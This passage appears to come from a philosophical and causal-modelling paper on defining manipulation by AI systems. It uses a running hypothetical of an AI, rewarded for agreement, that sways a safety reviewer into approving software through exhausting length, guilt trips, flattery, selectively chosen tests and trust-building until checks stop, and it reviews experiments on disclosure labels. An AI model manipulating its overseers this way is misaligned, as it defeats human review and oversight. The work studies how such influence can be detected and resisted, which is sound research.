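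Noggle's account handles appeals to emotion better than the bypassing account did. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, isn't manipulating the listener. In causal terms, though, Noggle's criterion depends on whether the sender is trying to move E and F away from the values they should have, and no longer on which path the influence takes.

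Barnhill accepts most of this account but finds it too broad. In one hypothetical case, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions will win re-election, and the president approves an invasion for that reason. The president falls short of an ideal by being far too self-interested, but Barnhill considers this advice, not manipulation. Barnhill does count it as manipulation when a father makes his daughter feel excessively guilty until she cancels a vacation. Barnhill explains that excessive guilt typically harms the person who feels it, while excessive self-interest typically benefits the person who has it. The published definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore covers only lapses that are against the target's self-interest, either typically or likely so in the present context.

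This clause gives an odd result for evaluators because it covers only the target's interests, while a safety reviewer decides on behalf of other people. Suppose the AI truthfully tells the judge that approving the software by Friday will lead to a promotion, and the judge lets this outweigh a worrying test result. The judge falls short as a safety reviewer but benefits personally, so by Barnhill's definition the AI probably hasn't manipulated anyone. Corruption may be a better name for this, but a criterion for AI persuasion should still cover it. Modeling the clause would also require a new variable for the judge's own welfare, downstream of the verdict, and data on how such lapses usually turn out.

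### When agreeing is the easy option

Pressure can work without any false belief or misplaced emotion. Suppose the AI makes clear that every rejection will bring another forty pages by morning. The judge correctly concludes that agreeing would be less work, and agrees. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a similar case in 1986, in which a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers on pressure treat it as one form of manipulation, not as a definition of manipulation in general.

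The judge's reasoning about the forty pages runs through E and contains no error. But it gives the judge a reason to *say* that the software is safe, not evidence that it *is* safe, and a diagram with a single E node doesn't distinguish the two.

In a 2025 book on manipulation, Noggle tries to unify pressure and trickery under a "mistake account", on which all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. The account fits a judge who thinks the software should be rejected but gives in. It fits less well if the judge calmly decides that a free evening matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

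### Tracking the facts

In a 2018 chapter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, makes the related claim that manipulators don't choose methods for their potential to reveal reasons. In a working paper, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin explains his idea using the example of ordinary persuaders, who typically stop if they notice halfway through that their argument is unsound, even if the listener is going along with it. A manipulator would have no such reason to stop.

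Another of Gorin's cases shows why tracking differs from being right. A presidential candidate cares only about global warming but adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them well. If those policies happen to be correct, the voters reach the right conclusion by good reasoning, but the candidate would have argued for bad policies if those had been popular.

Because tracking concerns what would have happened if things had been different, a causal model can represent at least part of it. For the judge, the relevant reasons depend on the facts about the software, T. We can therefore change the facts and see how much the chance of agreement changes:

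$$S = P(J = \text{agree} \mid do(T = \text{safe})) - P(J = \text{agree} \mid do(T = \text{unsafe}))$$

S is how sensitive the verdict is to the truth. It involves the path T → A → E → J, which is longer than the reasons path because it begins before the AI has written anything.

Suppose one AI wins the judge's approval 90% of the time whether or not the software is safe, so S = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A second AI wins it 90% of the time when the software is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't, so S = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If half of all releases are safe, the judge's approval is right 50% of the time with the first AI and about 82% of the time with the second.

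Truth-sensitivity fails the fixed-message test, as did the requirement that the judge's alarm fit the facts. If the software is safe, both AIs might send the same page reporting that every test for data loss passed. The page would affect the judge identically, but S is 0 for the first AI, which sends that page about every release, and 0.7 for the second. Truth-sensitivity is a causal condition, but it depends on the sender's policy as well as the paths into the judge.

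To learn whether the AI tracks the facts, someone needs to know what it would have written about unsafe software, which the judge's response to the page can't show. They could find out by giving the AI software with known bugs.

Truth-sensitivity also depends on the judge, so a low value doesn't show that the AI is at fault. For example, an honest AI would score zero if its judge approved everything.

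Nor does a high value show that the AI persuades by giving reasons. An AI might check the software carefully, then flatter the judge into approving good releases and frighten the judge into rejecting bad ones. It could easily score 0.7. Gorin calls the human equivalent "paternalistic manipulation", in which the manipulator wants people to do what they have reason to do but chooses the means only because they work. To exclude this, we can let the facts affect the verdict only through the judge's grasp of the reasons. Write a₁ for what the AI would send if the software were safe and a₀ for what it would send if the software were unsafe:

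$$S_E = P\big(J(E_{a_1}, F_{a_0}, W_{a_0}) = \text{agree}\big) - P\big(J(E_{a_0}, F_{a_0}, W_{a_0}) = \text{agree}\big)$$

If the AI relies entirely on flattery and fear, this measure is about zero. When reasons and tone interact, it has the same problem as the earlier measures. It still depends on the AI's policy, which determines a₁ and a₀.

Neither measure captures everything Gorin means by manipulation. The schemer who spends two months building trust makes statements that closely match the facts and would have changed if the facts had been different. Gorin still counts this as manipulation because the schemer values accuracy only as a way to gain trust. An AI that earns reward for agreement may likewise argue honestly only because its judge runs tests and catches false claims. That motive hardly affects the verdict at hand, but it greatly affects what the AI will do once the judge stops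 checking.

### The prosecutor and the rational judge

An influencer can also choose to make an influence track the facts only partly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a paper in economics, opens with an example. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the result whatever it is. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

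Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three out of every seven innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

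This is just enough for the judge to convict. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. If the investigation incriminated any more innocent people, an incriminating result would leave guilt less than 50% likely, and the judge would convict nobody.

The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. The judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so 70 verdicts out of 100 are right, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. An AI could do the same when seeking approval for software releases. If 30% of releases were safe, it could choose tests that every safe release passes and that three in seven unsafe ones also pass. It could then report every result truthfully to a judge who knew all this, and still get 60% of releases approved.

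On the bypassing account, this is not manipulation, because the whole effect depends on the judge's weighing of evidence. The judge is not under pressure either. Mills's definition doesn't apply, because the evidence is a genuine reason and exactly as strong as the judge takes it to be. Barnhill's self-interest clause applies only if the judge falls short of some ideal.

Noggle's account is harder to apply. When the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant, the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt rises from 30% to 50%, away from the truth, and the prosecutor welcomes this. But the investigation lowers the average squared error of the judge's estimates from 0.21 to 0.15, so the judge is better informed overall. *Manipulative Actions* also counts intentionally omitting relevant information as manipulative, but the prosecutor reports everything and has only chosen not to find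 out more.

For Renzo, the answer depends on what the judge's reasons are. If they are the available evidence, the judge responds to them perfectly. If they include the fact that a defendant is innocent, half of the convictions go against them, as the prosecutor intended. Gorin has the clearest grounds for objecting, since the prosecutor chose the investigation for its conviction rate and deliberately made it less accurate than it could have been. The investigation's truth-sensitivity is still 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, on a scale where no investigation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

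So an influencer can control much of the outcome even when the evaluator is rational and fully informed. Arguably, the prosecutor persuades the judge but has too much power over what evidence exists. If so, the remedy is to let someone else choose the tests, and training the judge to reason better wouldn't help.

### Reasons that cause beliefs in the wrong way

Even when the facts shape the message and the judge understands it, the step from understanding to verdict can go wrong. Donald Davidson illustrated the general problem in *Freedom to Act* (1973) with a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber realizes he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief are a reason for letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it *for* that reason. Philosophers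 call this a deviant causal chain.

Beliefs can come about in the same way. Suppose the AI gives the judge a sound proof that the software can't lose data. The judge understands it and, out of relief at finally understanding something, approves the software without considering what the proof supports. A good reason caused the approval, but the judge wasn't responding to its merits.

In the diagram this influence runs A → E → F → J. A judge who understands a real danger, feels appropriately alarmed and rejects the software is influenced along the same path, although that judge responds to the reason and the first judge only reacts to having grasped it. A modeler could add a variable for "takes the proof to support the conclusion", but that thought might cause the same careless relief. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action.

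A partial fix is to check whether the verdict depends on the quality of the reason, by replacing the proof with one that is as long and as satisfying to follow but has a gap. If the judge would still approve the software, relief probably caused the approval. Unlike truth-sensitivity, this condition passes the fixed-message test, because it concerns how this judge would respond to different arguments, whoever sent them. But the person running the check must already know which proof is better.

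### The standard for a good reason

Each of these accounts relies on such a standard. Mills's account requires a way to tell which reasons are bad, Noggle's and Barnhill's require a specification of the ideals, and Gorin's and Renzo's require a way to tell which reasons people should respond to. A causal model that predicts a message will raise the judge's alarm to 7 on a ten-point scale can't establish that 3 would have been the fitting level.

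*Manipulative Actions* concedes that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant to a situation, a problem that has long troubled AI researchers, and that reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or mere annoyance. Noggle considers three possible standards: what is objectively ideal, what the target considers ideal, and what the influencer considers ideal for the target. He chooses the third, partly by analogy with lying. People lie when they assert something they don't believe, even if it turns out to be true. This choice also means people can tell whether they are acting manipulatively.

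The drawback is that sincerity rules out manipulation. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively, though he says this might be even worse than manipulation. Applied to AI, the standard fails the fixed-message test, because two AIs could send the same alarming page and only the one that considered the alarm excessive would be manipulating the judge. We would also have to work out what an AI considers fitting, if it considers anything fitting at all. And if training on the judge's verdicts gradually changed the AI's view of how much alarm is fitting, the same conduct could stop counting as manipulation.

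An objective standard avoids this. If we also drop the requirement of intent, it passes the fixed-message test, because the judge's alarm is either excessive or not, whoever caused it. But then someone has to say what the right amount is. The target's own standard is easier to discover, but it would permit any amount of soothing for a judge who likes to be soothed. (Christian Tarsney's proposal for AI is to ask instead what people would endorse under better conditions for judging.)

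The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also challenges accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's to say what kind of reason counts, since reasons can be moral or prudential, objective or subjective, and so on. A looming deadline may be a good prudential reason for the judge to approve the software, but it isn't evidence that the software is safe. Philosophers also disagree about whether some influences give reasons at all. Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* discusses Neil Levy's defense of nudges against the charge that they fail to give reasons. If a doctor's choice to say "90% survive" amounts to a recommendation, then a patient who responds to it may be weighing evidence, and part of the framing effect belongs in E.

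A modeler could add a standard to the diagram with a variable that marks each argument as good or bad, and then estimate how much of the AI's success came from good arguments. But data on how judges respond wouldn't show whether the marks were correct. For a narrow question, such as how likely the software is to lose data, probability theory and a record of past failures provide much of the standard, and the prosecutor's judge meets it completely. It is harder to say how much a small risk to a hospital's records should worry someone. Two modelers could agree on every arrow and probability and still disagree about whether the AI manipulated the judge, because only one of them thinks the judge was more frightened than the risk warranted.

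## Covertness as a condition on what the evaluator knows

Defining manipulation as hidden influence is appealing partly because it requires no standard for good reasons or fitting emotions, only facts about what the target knew. For example, two modelers who disagree about how much alarm a risk deserves may still agree about what the judge noticed.

The political theorist Alan Ware gave an early version of the covertness condition in 1981, which says that the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how someone is influencing them. Alan Strudler's 2005 version adds a causal claim. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator changes someone's behavior through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Strudler considers this enough for manipulation but allows that there may be other kinds of manipulation.

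In an especially influential version, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This would explain why people who later discover the manipulation feel "played", because they realize they didn't understand their own motives at the time. On this definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. Susser and colleagues add that the benefit might justify it.

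The covertness condition also distinguishes two earlier cases. The voters who hear Jones quote Scripture reason their way to supporting him, but they don't know why he chose the quotations, so his influence is at least partly hidden. Nothing is hidden from the prosecutor's judge, who knows exactly how the investigation works.

### What can be hidden

A judge who knows a good deal about the forty-page argument can still miss how it is influencing them or what the AI is trying to achieve. The soothing tone may affect the judge without the judge noticing. Or the judge may notice a growing willingness to agree without realizing that the document's length is causing it. The judge may think the AI is only summarizing test results, when its aim is to get the software approved. Or the judge may know that the AI is seeking approval but think its goal is to give hospitals good software, when it is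 pursuing a reward for agreement.

The existence of an influence, its mechanism, its aim and the sender's motive can each be hidden separately. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favor a similarly divided definition of subliminal techniques. It covers cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. Regulators would have to check for each kind of unawareness separately.

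Some philosophers focus on the sender's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. A target could notice the influence and still be wrong about the intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that hiding the intention may make the target less likely to think about resisting. But it also notes that a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the aim. It doubts that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the nagger could plausibly deny it.

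The definition of the variable W, the judge's awareness of the influence, must therefore specify what the judge is aware of. Even then, "the influence was hidden" could be expressed as a condition in the judge's diagram in at least three ways.

### Unawareness as a state

The simplest translation is that W = 0 when the judge reaches a verdict. We can add that W would stay at 0 even if someone made the judge stop and ask what was affecting the decision, to capture the idea that the judge couldn't easily have found out.

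This condition can be met even when what the judge missed made no difference, such as a soothing tone that had no effect. It also covers harmless help. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, mentions a nurse who assists at an operation without the patient noticing. The nurse isn't hiding anything, and nobody would call this manipulation. Similarly, the judge might not notice that the AI put the most important results first, which made the argument easier to follow.

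Klenk doesn't press this example, because defenders of covertness claim only that manipulation must be hidden, not that all hidden influence is manipulation. Susser and colleagues also require intention and the exploitation of a vulnerability. But an AI trained to avoid W = 0, with no further condition, would have to announce every improvement to its layout.

### Awareness as a moderator

Strudler's phrase "only because" suggests a comparison. We can set the judge's awareness from outside and see how much the message's effect changes. Let a be the real message and a\* the reference message, as before. The effect at awareness level w is

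$$\Delta(w) = P(J = \text{agree} \mid do(A = a, W = w)) - P(J = \text{agree} \mid do(A = a^*, W = w))$$

An influence relies on being hidden to the extent that Δ(1) is smaller than Δ(0). Suppose the AI mentions in passing, several times, that other reviewers approved similar releases quickly, so that rejection starts to feel eccentric. Compare this with the guilt trip about the developers' lost weekends. With invented numbers:

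| Tactic | Judge aware of it? | Agreement with reference message | Agreement with tactic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mentions | No | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Passing mentions | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Guilt trip | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Guilt trip | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Disclosure reduces the effect of the passing mentions from 0.7 to 0.3 and does not change the effect of the guilt trip. Out of 100 judges, the passing mentions produce 70 extra approvals when hidden and 30 when disclosed. If the tactic never puts off a judge who would have approved anyway, and disclosure never persuades anyone to approve, then 40 of those 70 judges approved only because they were unaware of the tactic. Strudler's description fits only those 40, although all 70 read the same page.

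The causal graph doesn't show whether awareness moderates the effect of tone. Suppose one judge scores the software as E + (1 − W) × F, so that awareness cancels the effect of tone. Another scores it as E + F − 3W, so that awareness lowers every score by 3 points. If the tone raises F from 0 to 3, it adds 3 points to either judge's score when W = 0. When W = 1, it adds nothing to the first judge's score but still adds 3 points to the second's. Both judges have the same graph, with arrows from E, F and W to J, because an arrow from W means only that awareness makes some difference. The judges differ only in their functions, so a test that uses only the graph, such as the one for instrumental control incentives, can't detect whether awareness is a moderator.

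A shrinking effect doesn't always mean that the influence avoided the judge's reasoning, either. Suppose safe software passes every test, unsafe software has an even chance of passing each one, and the judge initially thinks the software is 50% likely to be safe. If the AI reports one test chosen at random, a pass should raise this to 67%. If the AI runs ten tests and reports only one that the software passed, the pass is almost no evidence of safety, because unsafe software fails all ten only about once in a thousand times. A judge who learns that the AI selects its evidence this way should go back to about 50%.

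Here disclosure removes nearly the whole effect by improving how the judge weighs the evidence. Representing this in the diagram requires an arrow from W to E. The moderator condition can't distinguish this case from one in which awareness merely cancels the effect of a soothing tone, because Δ(1) is smaller than Δ(0) in both.

### Concealment as a path

Messages can also cause the unawareness on which they rely. Suppose the AI opens its argument with the line "This is a neutral summary of the test results." Because of that line, the judge doesn't notice the reassuring tone of what follows. Take the same page without the line as the reference message. The effect of concealment is then

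$$S_W = P\big(J(E_a, F_a, W_a) = \text{agree}\big) - P\big(J(E_a, F_a, W_{a^*}) = \text{agree}\big)$$

This holds the judge's reasons and mood at the values that the real page produces and changes only the judge's awareness of the tone. In the earlier example with a threshold of 6, noticing the tone was enough to make the judge reject the page instead of approving it. If the opening line keeps the judge from noticing the tone, that disguise causes the approval.

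The effect runs along A → W → J, so this is a condition on paths, and it is narrower than the moderator condition. A judge who already knew nothing about persuasive writing may miss the tone whether or not the AI disguises it. The tone's effect then depends on the judge's ignorance, but the AI's message didn't cause that ignorance, so S_W is zero.

### The same page from another sender

All three translations pass the fixed-message test if W refers to the influence itself or to its mechanism. No matter who wrote the page, it produces the same awareness in the same judge, and raising that awareness changes the page's effect in the same way.

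Belohrad's and Whitfield's accounts, which appeal to hidden aims and motives, can't be conditions only on the paths into the judge. Suppose the judge believes that the writer of a page wants only a correct verdict. If an AI rewarded for correct verdicts wrote the page, the belief is true and the motive isn't hidden. The belief is false, and the motive hidden, if the same page came from an AI rewarded for agreement. The page and the judge are the same in both cases, so whether the motive is hidden depends on the sender.

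Susser and colleagues say that attempted covertness is central to manipulation, but also that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. Their account therefore gives different results depending on whether the criterion is the attempt or its success. Whether there was an attempt depends on the sender, so a criterion based on attempts fails the fixed-message test.

Klenk objects to the success version. A car salesperson might appeal to a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues would think of the car. Under the success version, this isn't manipulation if the buyer sees through it. Klenk thinks that whether it is manipulative should depend on what the salesperson does, not on the buyer's alertness or luck. Klenk also worries that governments that accept the success version might try to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

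This objection is weaker if we separate whether the AI acted manipulatively from whether it succeeded in manipulating the judge. Klenk has some sympathy for that distinction, but replies that defenders of covertness are making a claim about manipulative behavior. Both questions matter to an AI developer, because a tactic that fails on an alert judge may work on a tired one.

### Influence in the open

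The most common objection to requiring covertness is that some manipulation is obvious. Klenk cites Barnhill's example of the father and the canceled vacation, in which the guilt trip can be obvious to the daughter. In a case from Gorin, someone competing for a promotion openly encourages a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who is about to turn 30 and sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why companies pay for it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

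Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like anything else that bears on a decision. This fits the passing mentions, which lose more than half their effect when disclosed, but not the guilt trip in the table, which works just as well when disclosed even though the judge takes it into account.

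Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer a reply that would leave no room for open manipulation. They argue that an influence people are aware of is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Klenk describes a similar dilemma and thinks that avoiding it is the best theoretical reason for requiring covertness, though not a good enough one.

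Suppose the judge knows that the AI brought up the developers' weekends to cause guilt, resents this, and approves the software anyway. The judge hasn't assented to the guilt trip, so under the reply it counts as coercion. But Carroll and colleagues take their definition of coercion from Allen Wood, who defines it as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. The judge could have rejected the software and put up with an uncomfortable evening, so the AI didn't coerce the judge by that definition. The case therefore falls between the two categories, where people usually put manipulation.

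The claim about assent also has a gap. A judge who tends to put things off might ask the AI to nag until the review is finished. The judge knows about the nagging and agreed to it, but nagging offers no reasons to assess, so it isn't rational persuasion. It would count as persuasion if the word covered any influence without deception or coercion, but then calling something persuasion would no longer imply that it works by giving reasons.

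Whether a guilt trip counts as persuasion depends on what the judge has to assent to. If agreeing with the conclusion is enough, every successful guilt trip counts, but most don't if the judge has to agree to the method. The message itself can also produce the assent. An AI might write, "A reviewer who cares about people would want to hear this," and the judge, already feeling guilty, might accept that the guilt is deserved. "Meaningful" assent would presumably exclude this. One way to model the exclusion is to add a variable for assent and require that the tactic not cause it. The judge who asked for nagging in advance meets this requirement. The requirement applies to paths from the message to the judge's assent, and awareness alone doesn't show that it is met.

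### What disclosure changes

Researchers can test whether awareness weakens an influence. Most experiments do this by giving some people a label or a warning and comparing the results. Simply asking people what they noticed isn't enough. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether an AI changed their behavior may prompt them to say yes. In the model, the question is itself an intervention on W.

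Labeling a message as AI-written seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. About 95% of those who saw a label did believe it, whereas only 31% of those without one thought that an AI was the author. Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when these carried an AI label, though people can rate an argument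 as weak and still be swayed by it.

Knowing what the AI is trying to do matters more than knowing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Without disclosure, attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the policy. With a prominent AI label they moved 13.1 points, which is unsurprising, since at least 98% of people in every group realized that they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including its aim, its method and the order to conceal its goal, and their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed these together, so they can't say which one mattered.

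A vaguer warning, that an AI might have an aim, can work about as well as telling people the aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Averaged over both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

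Disclosing tactics during the conversation produced the largest reduction. In the experiment behind *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful choice. After the AI's third reply, some of them began to see labels on its manipulative messages that explained the tactic and the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points in the AI's direction, compared with 15.3 for people without the labels. The labels were unusually accurate because they came from the AI's own plan for each reply. When the researchers had another model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators.

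Flattery is harder to counter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and consider it less objective. The banner didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how large its influence was, and the estimates don't rule out that the warning modestly reduced it. Still, the result resembles the guilt trip in the table. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which the warnings didn't change. *Warning people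 that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) also found, in three studies, that ads matched to people's personalities kept their advantage when a pop-up disclosed the targeting.

| Experiment | What people became aware of | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | The author was an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label only | Almost nothing new | None detected |
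| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full disclosure | Aim, method and concealment | 12.6 to 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | Possible persuasion and selective evidence; for some, the aim | 48% smaller |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Tactics and hidden incentives | 15.3 to 3.3 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A tendency to flatter | No reliable reduction |

These results are awkward for the moderator condition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued from facts and evidence and lost half its effect after disclosure, so by this condition it relied heavily on being hidden. The flattering chatbot lost little or nothing, so it relied on being hidden much less, although flattery is a standard example of manipulation. Defenders of covertness can fairly reply that the factual chatbot did hide its goal. But people who learn that a campaign has chosen the facts also have good reason to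 give those facts less weight, as the judge did with the selected test. Participants who read the instructions did report arguing back more, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this after the change in attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the smaller effect.

For comparison, researchers could give the same general warning to people talking to an AI that presents both sides fairly. If that AI's influence also fell by half, the warning would be making people distrust AI arguments in general, and the drop would be little evidence of whether any particular argument had depended on concealment.

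## Intent as a condition on why the message was chosen

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost half its influence once people could read its instructions, which revealed its aim. Some philosophers think a message is manipulative because of why the sender chose it, whether or not anyone finds out.

Suppose two AI systems each send the judge the sentence "Three other hospitals have already approved this release." The first picked it at random from a thousand true statements about the software. The second predicted how likely this judge was to agree after reading each of those statements, and sent the one with the highest predicted likelihood. The judge doesn't know which system is writing. If only the second system manipulated the judge, then by the fixed-message test, the paths from the message to the verdict can't be the reason.

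The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a comparison that helps explain why people distinguish unavoidable influence from deliberate influence. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, and one of them uses this as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, writers have to put some fact first and may sway readers a little whichever they pick, but that doesn't excuse choosing the order in order to sway them.

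The difference between the two systems is still causal. Suppose the judge had a low opinion of other hospitals, so that the sentence made agreement less likely. The second system, if it knew this, would send something else, while the first would be just as likely to send the sentence as before. The second system's choice depends on the *function* that turns messages into verdicts, or at least on its estimate of that function, so no causal arrow has to run from the verdict back to the earlier message. Following earlier work, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines an agent by this kind of dependence, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

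Intent is therefore a condition on what caused the system to choose the message. But a system can take the effects of its messages into account without intending all of them, so we also need a way to tell which effects it intends.

### What the sender is trying to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome if it wouldn't have done *a* had *a* made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done instead, they assume that it maximizes expected utility.

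Under the first definition, an agent intends an action if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to do better. Davidson's climber is a test case. His grip loosens because the thought of letting go unnerves him. By that point he has no alternative, so under this definition he doesn't intend to let go.

For effects, the definition compares the message *a* with alternatives *a′* from a reference set. Take some variables O, and suppose the AI sends *a′* but O still takes the values that *a* would have given it. The AI intends its effect on O if that makes some alternative at least as good as *a*:

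$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a}] \leq \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}[U_{a',\,O=O_a}]$$

O must also be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails for every smaller set of variables. Otherwise we could add any side effect to O and call it intended.

O has to be a set because people can have several motives. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where two people he wants dead are having lunch, and either death alone would be enough reason for him to do it. He would still plant the bomb if one death were guaranteed without it, but not if both were, so he intends both.

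Whether an effect counts as intended can depend on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and funds a program that supports five schools and four clinics. A rival program would support two schools and five clinics. If we compare the chosen program with the rival, the philanthropist intends only to support schools, because if the five schools were guaranteed either way, the philanthropist would switch to the rival for its extra clinic. If we compare it with doing nothing, the philanthropist intends to support both. For an AI, we have to decide whether to compare the forty-page argument with silence, a bare list of test results or the most honest argument it could have written.

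The choice of variables matters too. If the modeler leaves the judge's fatigue out of the diagram, no calculation can show that the AI meant to tire the judge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

### Side effects the sender expects

A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He would do the same even if the passengers would survive, so by the definition above he doesn't intend to kill them. English law can still treat him as intending their deaths. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions for AI systems on legal ones, partly so that what developers mean by intent might match what a court would decide.

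Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. The result needn't be likely, since an assassin who takes a shot that will probably miss still intends to hit. The agent also intends any step necessary for a result it intends.

An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the agent judges it almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action together with the intended result. The second condition covers a bomber whose bomb has only a small chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the bomber gets what he wants, so he obliquely intends their deaths. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds such a clause to Halpern and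 Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

Suppose the AI writes forty pages because nothing shorter would answer the judge's questions. It knows the length will exhaust the judge, although the exhaustion won't help its case. It obliquely intends the exhaustion. We might blame the AI for being inconsiderate, but calling this manipulation seems wrong. Oblique intent is therefore probably too broad a criterion for manipulation.

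Ashton's definition of direct intent has a related problem. An agent can meet the fourth condition through an "implicit aim", which requires only that the agent estimated some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this makes the exhaustion *directly* intended, because a shorter document would have been less tiring. The passengers' deaths would be directly intended for the same reason, and oblique intent would cover few cases.

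The law ranks recklessness and negligence below these forms of intent. Recklessness is consciously taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence is taking a risk one should have been aware of. Both require an outside standard for which risks are reasonable. Ashton adds that automation makes small risks add up. If an AI sends 1,000 readers a message that has a 0.5% chance of badly misleading each of them, and their reactions are independent, the chance that it badly misleads at least one is over 99%.

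### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

Carroll and colleagues avoid attributing intentions to AI and write instead of systems that act "as if" they were pursuing an incentive. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that it isn't clear what this means, and propose a test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

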